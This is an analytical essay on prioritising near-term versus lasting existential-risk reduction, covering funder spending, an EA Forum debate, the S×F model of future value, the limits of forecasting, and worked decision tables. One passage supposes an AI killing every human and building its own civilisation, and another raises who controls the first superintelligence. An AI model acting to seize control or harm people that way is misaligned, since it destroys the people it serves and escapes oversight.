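Near-term work would not be enough if every generation of AI brought new dangers, or if rival owners of AI kept threatening one another. It would also not be enough if AI progress stalled before superintelligence, because humanity would then have to deal with engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons without superintelligence's help. In these cases people would still need treaties, inspectors and defences that work for a very long time, even if AI alignment succeeded completely.

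The transition may also be the best opportunity to influence what comes after it. The first people to control superintelligence could decide who else gets access, which agreements they can enforce and whether anyone can later overrule them. Safety work can therefore backfire if it ignores these questions. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent and the chance of later failure is 20 percent. If giving one company unchecked control halved the AI risk but raised the chance of later failure to 30 percent, the chance of avoiding both would fall from 72 to 66.5 percent.

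## Why is there no agreement, and what would research have to show?

Nobody knows how dangerous the centuries after advanced AI arrives would be, so people can accept every formula used so far and still support opposite plans. Funders have to choose anyway, and two of the main ones focus their catastrophic risk work on AI and engineered pandemics.

### How funders divide the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation that supports work on catastrophic risks, recommended 89 organisations for funding in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, puts the total at about $34 million. AI received 86 percent of it, or roughly $29 million, and biosecurity received 7 percent. All other subjects shared the remaining 7 percent, about $2.4 million.

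Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 to causes that also include global health and farm animals. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A separate fund for work on catastrophic risks outside its AI and biosecurity funds has given more than $400 million in over 250 grants. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* explains that this work also focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, so the fund is not mainly a budget for general capacity. Research leaned the same way in 2022, according to the call for projects in *Optimal strategies for existential security*.

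These figures sort spending by danger and don't show how long its effects will last. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan, for example, consists of protective equipment, buildings that resist pathogens, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. All four would help against unforeseen diseases, and some could work for decades, yet they count as spending on one named danger. Philanthropy is also a small part of total spending. Governments already spend heavily on education and diplomacy, which is why Greaves and Tarsney suspect that extra money for many broad goals achieves little.

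Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to move money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. To apply that rule here, it would need to know how much good a dollar spent on reducing later risk does. It says in its letter that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and that it divides its funding among several approaches. Three of its longest-serving specialists in big-picture AI strategy left in 2025, and it says it increasingly needs researchers who can turn such work into funding plans. So the missing research includes turning general arguments into a list of specific things to fund.

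### A vote on a different question

In March 2025, EA Forum users spent a week debating a question that sounds close to this one. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked whether one more talented person or willing funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures where "we survive". *Best of*, the organisers' summary of the week, shows the final vote as an image rather than in numbers. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because voters understood the question in different ways.

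A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, so preventing that would count as improving the futures where "we" survive. Cotton-Barratt therefore voted against the statement, even though he thinks the existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely found the definition so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Tremlett suggested that a takeover by AI without moral value should count as extinction, and Cotton-Barratt replied that this would build a moral judgement into the question.

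The debate also did not address whether to aim for lasting safety. Existential security requires avoiding both extinction and permanent dystopia, but the statement put these on opposite sides. The statement also did not distinguish a measure that works for ten years from one that works for a thousand, so someone who wanted to stockpile masks for the next pandemic and someone who wanted a permanent worldwide system for detecting pathogens could both have voted to prioritise preventing extinction.

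jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected that few measures fall predictably on one side of the debate's line, so settling the question would guide few decisions. Peter Wildeford similarly pointed out that much policy work on catastrophes deals with many kinds of threat at once. These objections are weaker when the choice is between near-term and lasting protection, since some measures differ clearly in how long they work. A six-week delay in training an AI model is over in six weeks, while a permanent inspectorate might examine every later model.

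The comments show how far apart the voters' factual beliefs were. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant put the chance of extinction within five years at over 50 percent unless people intervene, and another put the chance of "doom" within 20 years at about 0.5 percent. If the risk is the same every year, these estimates work out to at least 13 percent and about 0.025 percent a year, so the first is about 500 times the second. The first participant thought many opponents would change their votes if they shared the higher estimate, and suggested surveying such assumptions alongside the votes.

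### Facts, methods and values

The factual disagreement is about how large near-term and later risks are, and how hard each is to reduce. In the debate, tractability often mattered more than importance. One participant, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Tarsney separates two reasons for pessimism about tractability. People may lack the power to change the far future, or they may have it but not know which actions would help. Better research could solve the second problem, but if the first is real, research could only confirm it.

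The methodological disagreement is about how much weak evidence should change someone's mind. Greaves and Tarsney call the probabilities behind many long-term projects "squishy". They suggest that people might start out fairly confident that any one choice barely affects humanity's long-term prospects, and let ambiguous evidence move them only a little. Suppose a study estimates that a programme would cut later risk by one percentage point. Someone whose starting guess was zero will expect a cut of half a point if they give the study and the guess equal weight, but only a tenth of a point if they give the guess nine times as much weight as the study.

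A second methodological dispute is about the smallest probability that should influence a decision. Tarsney finds that on some plausible views of the world, the case for long-term work relies on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. More data about pandemics or treaties won't persuade someone who refuses in principle to act on such chances.

The moral disagreement is about what survival is worth. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that a future without a near-term catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, approximates the expected value of the future as

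S × F,

where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. F falls if a later catastrophe is likely, and also if survivors would build a mediocre society.

In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill uses a 20 percent existential risk as an illustration, which makes the chance of survival (S) 80 percent. He puts the value of the future if we survive (F) at 10 percent of the best possible future or less. If F is 10 percent, adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S. If F were 90 percent, a point added to S would be worth slightly more. People who agree on this century's risk can therefore still disagree about whether to work on S or F, because they disagree about how high F is.

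Some people think F could be negative. John Salter argued in Tremlett's thread that the far future looks bad on average on the present trajectory, so reducing extinction risk makes matters worse. If a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good, survival is worth having in expectation when the good future is more likely than the bad one. But for someone who gives suffering three times as much weight, the good future must be more than 75 percent likely. People disagree about both that weight and the chance of each kind of future, and research can help only with the chance.

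Survey evidence suggests that methods and values matter more to how people prioritise some dangers than others. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of survey results from Rethink Priorities, people who endorsed longtermism were more likely to prioritise AI risk. So were people who endorsed risk neutrality, which treats a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives as equal to saving ten for certain, while people who deferred to mainstream experts were less likely to. These beliefs had little relationship with support for biosecurity or nuclear security. This suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on pandemics than on AI, though the associations don't prove that the beliefs cause the priorities.

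People with the same evidence and similar training can still disagree. Greaves and Tarsney, for example, say that they often lean in different directions on which arguments in their joint paper succeed.

### What researchers would have to estimate

Most published estimates of total risk give one figure for this century. To find out how the risk is spread over time, researchers could ask specialists how likely a catastrophe is in each of several periods, assuming none has happened earlier. They could also ask about different conditions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be between 2100 and 2200 if superintelligent AI were already in use and under control. Rewording the questions would help check whether each person's answers are consistent. The main weakness is that consistent answers can still be wrong, and nobody will be able to check the later ones for generations.

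Historians could study how long each measure's effect lasts by taking every arms treaty or safety agency from a given period, including the obscure ones, and recording how long each kept working. This would avoid the bias in the small sample of institutions for future generations. To test whether a measure would have come later anyway, researchers could count how many narrowly defeated bills passed within a few years.

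History is too short to show that anything lasts very long. Suppose researchers followed 100 treaties for 50 years each and none of them ended. Those 5,000 treaty-years would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 0.06 percent a year. At that rate, a treaty has only an even chance of lasting about 1,150 years.

Some effects also grow before they fade. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A model in which every effect decays from the start would miss this growth. But the example comes from a funder's letter, and such letters tend to feature successes.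 The record also covers only seven years.

Researchers could estimate what it costs to lower existential risk by one percentage point by estimating each step between the spending and the risk. For air filters, engineers can measure how much the filters slow the spread of test particles. Epidemiologists can then model how much that lowers the chance of a global pandemic. Someone still has to guess how many such pandemics would have been existential catastrophes. If each of these three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

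Estimating the effect on later risk takes more steps, because it also requires the chance that the measure survives and the chance that nobody would otherwise have introduced it later. The resources needed to reduce risk can also change quickly. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that a shortage of money and talent, rather than of useful research directions, had become the main obstacle in technical AI safety, so an estimate made a year or two earlier would already have been out of date.

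Research would have to show which causes several dangers share. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a war between great powers. Two dangers each carry a 25 percent risk if the war happens and a 5 percent risk if it doesn't, so each carries a 10 percent risk overall. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 18.25 percent. Preventing the war would lower that total by 8.5 percentage points, slightly more than eliminating one of the dangers would. If the war made no difference to either danger, preventing it would not lower the total.

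Specialists in each danger could estimate its risk with and without a great-power war, and researchers could combine the estimates. But experts on pathogens may know little about how wars start, and there have been too few great-power wars in recent history to check their estimates.

To estimate how a safety measure would affect freedom and the value of the future, researchers could list the emergency powers that democracies have adopted since 1945 and record how many lapsed on time and how many governments later used for other purposes. This record would be a better starting point for estimating the danger of abuse than hypothetical examples, but AI could make future powers much harder to remove than past ones. Expressing a loss of freedom as a percentage of the future's value would also depend on moral judgments that people disagree about.

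To learn which options expire and when, researchers could identify the event that would close off each one, such as the signing of a treaty or the arrival of a certain AI ability, and ask forecasters when to expect it. A safeguard that people can still build in 2060 can wait, but a rule about who controls the first superintelligence has to be in place before that system exists. This method is weak because it depends on forecasts of AI progress, which have recently been poor.

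### One decision under uncertainty

A funder can work out which unknown matters most without settling all this first. In the two-period model, for example, a funder might give equal credence to two pairs of risks. In one pair, near-term and later risk are both one in six. In the other, near-term risk is 10 percent and later risk is 90 percent. Cutting either risk helps in the long run only if humanity also survives the other period. The table gives the resulting gain in the chance of surviving both periods, in percentage points.

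| | Risks of 1/6 and 1/6 | Risks of 10% and 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point off near-term risk | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| One point off later risk | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

On average, reducing later risk by one point is worth about 1.86 times as much as reducing near-term risk by one point. The funder should therefore work on later risk unless reducing it by a point costs more than 1.86 times as much.

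Suppose a study could establish which pair is right. The next table gives the better choice before and after the study for different costs. The last column is the largest share of the budget the funder should be willing to spend on the study, assuming the result is immediate and twice as much money removes twice as much risk.

| Cost of a later point, compared with a near-term point | Best choice now | If both risks are 1/6 | If they are 10% and 90% | Share worth spending on the study |
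|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Later | Either | Later | Nothing |
| 1.5 times | Later | Near-term | Later | 19% |
| 2 times | Near-term | Near-term | Later | 27% |
| 5 times | Near-term | Near-term | Later | 8% |
| 10 times | Near-term | Near-term | Near-term | Nothing |

If reducing later risk by one point costs 1.5 times as much as reducing near-term risk by one point, the funder should start with later risk and switch to near-term risk if the study finds that both risks are one in six. If it costs twice as much, the funder should start with near-term risk and switch to later risk if the study finds the other pair of estimates. If the costs are equal or differ by a factor of ten, the study's findings would not change the funder's choice.

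A less reliable study that picked the right pair four times out of five would still be worth 17 percent of the budget if a later point costs twice as much. If a later point costs five times as much, it would be worthless, because neither result would be convincing enough to change the decision. It therefore makes sense to roughly estimate the costs before paying for a better estimate of the risks.

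The cost of reducing risk may also depend on which pair is right. If later risk is 90 percent because people keep inventing new weapons, lowering it by one percentage point could be far harder than if it came from one persistent rivalry. If that cost 20 times as much as lowering near-term risk by a point, spending on near-term risk would be the better choice, even with later risk at 90 percent.

Waiting for a study can lose more value than the study costs. If a later point costs twice as much as a near-term one, knowing the right pair raises the average gain from 0.47 to 0.64 points for each near-term point the budget could buy. But if a tenth of the remaining opportunities disappeared each year, a five-year study would leave 59 percent of them, and the informed choice would gain only 0.38 points, less than the 0.47 from acting without the study. The longest wait worth accepting would be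 about three years. If the study would take longer, a funder should act on the best guess now and fund the research at the same time.

Two choices with the same average gain can also differ in how badly they might turn out. At a cost ratio of 1.86, both gain 0.47 points on average, but spending on later risk gains 0.45 or 0.48, depending on which pair is right, while spending on near-term risk gains 0.83 or 0.10. A risk-neutral funder would be indifferent, but one who dislikes the chance of achieving almost nothing would choose later risk. This methodological disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the costs and on the credence in each pair.

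### How far ahead can people forecast?

Existing models show that a measure's value depends heavily on how long its protection lasts. But to use them, researchers must estimate both that duration and the level of risk in 2300, and the record of long-range forecasting is discouraging.

Tarsney reviews the evidence on long-term forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics fell towards chance by about five years ahead. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser argues that Tetlock's data are less bleak, because the experts still did clearly better than chance at five years. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found some statistical evidence that long-term technology forecasts do worse than random guesses.

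Muehlhauser surveyed long-term forecasts, defined as those looking at least ten years ahead. Even at that range, he could draw few firm conclusions, because old forecasts are often vague, give no probabilities and vary in difficulty in ways that are hard to judge. Tarsney knows of no data set for forecasts more than a century ahead. Few people are known to have correctly predicted the effects of their own actions over centuries, though the founders of some family fortunes may have.

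Short-range forecasts about AI have also gone wrong. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, new AI models have reached benchmarks much faster than most specialists or superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) predicted, though the specialists came closer. Coefficient Giving's chief executive admits to half expecting a slowdown in each of the last few years and being wrong each time. If experts can misjudge the next two or three years of the technology that Ord considers most dangerous, any estimate of risk over the next century needs very wide error bars.

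Poor foresight weakens the case for both approaches. Someone who wants to build lasting institutions has to predict that they will survive and still be useful. Someone who works on near-term dangers avoids part of this problem, because extinction is permanent and they don't have to forecast whether its effects will last. But near-term work has enormous long-term value only if later risk is fairly low, and judging that also requires predictions about distant centuries.

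Forecasters could still produce useful evidence within a few years by predicting whether particular treaties will be in force in 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, how many DNA orders companies will screen, and whether safety agencies will keep their budgets. Researchers could then measure how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, and which kinds of question stay predictable longest. That would improve estimates of how long protection lasts over the next few decades, although applying the results to the next millennium would still be speculative. Greaves and Tarsney consider work on improving long-term forecasting quite neglected. Better forecasting would also help people notice new dangers earlier.

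### Which answers would change the plan

The table shows how answers to the six questions would affect the choice. It includes general protection alongside lasting protection because shared causes are a reason for broad measures, whether or not those measures last.

| Question | Answers that favour tackling named dangers now | Answers that favour lasting or general protection |
|---|---|---|
| When does the risk fall? | Mostly in the next few decades | Much of it later, from dangers that present work doesn't touch |
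| How long do effects last? | Most institutions soon close, or would have arisen anyway | Some designs last for centuries and would not otherwise exist |
| What does a point cost? | Later risk costs so much more to reduce that its greater value doesn't compensate | Later risk is nearly as cheap to reduce |
| Do dangers share causes? | Each has its own cause and remedy | A few causes, such as great-power war, drive several |
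| What are the side effects? | Lasting protection needs powers that rulers could abuse | Defences work without giving anyone power over others |
| Which options expire? | The danger will arrive before new institutions are ready | A chance to set durable rules is about to close |

No single row settles the question. For instance, most of the risk could lie in the distant future, while every known way of reducing it works only for a short time. The best plan might then be to deal with present dangers and fund research into longer-lasting measures.

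A mix also makes sense if each further reduction gets harder. Suppose the earlier and later risks are both one in six, and every $1 billion spent on either halves the remaining risk. Spending $2 billion on one would raise the chance of surviving both periods by 10.4 percentage points, while spending $1 billion on each would raise it by 14.6. But if the earlier risk were 10 percent and the later risk 90 percent, spending all $2 billion on the later risk would raise the chance from 9 to about 70 percent, while an equal split would raise it to 52 percent.
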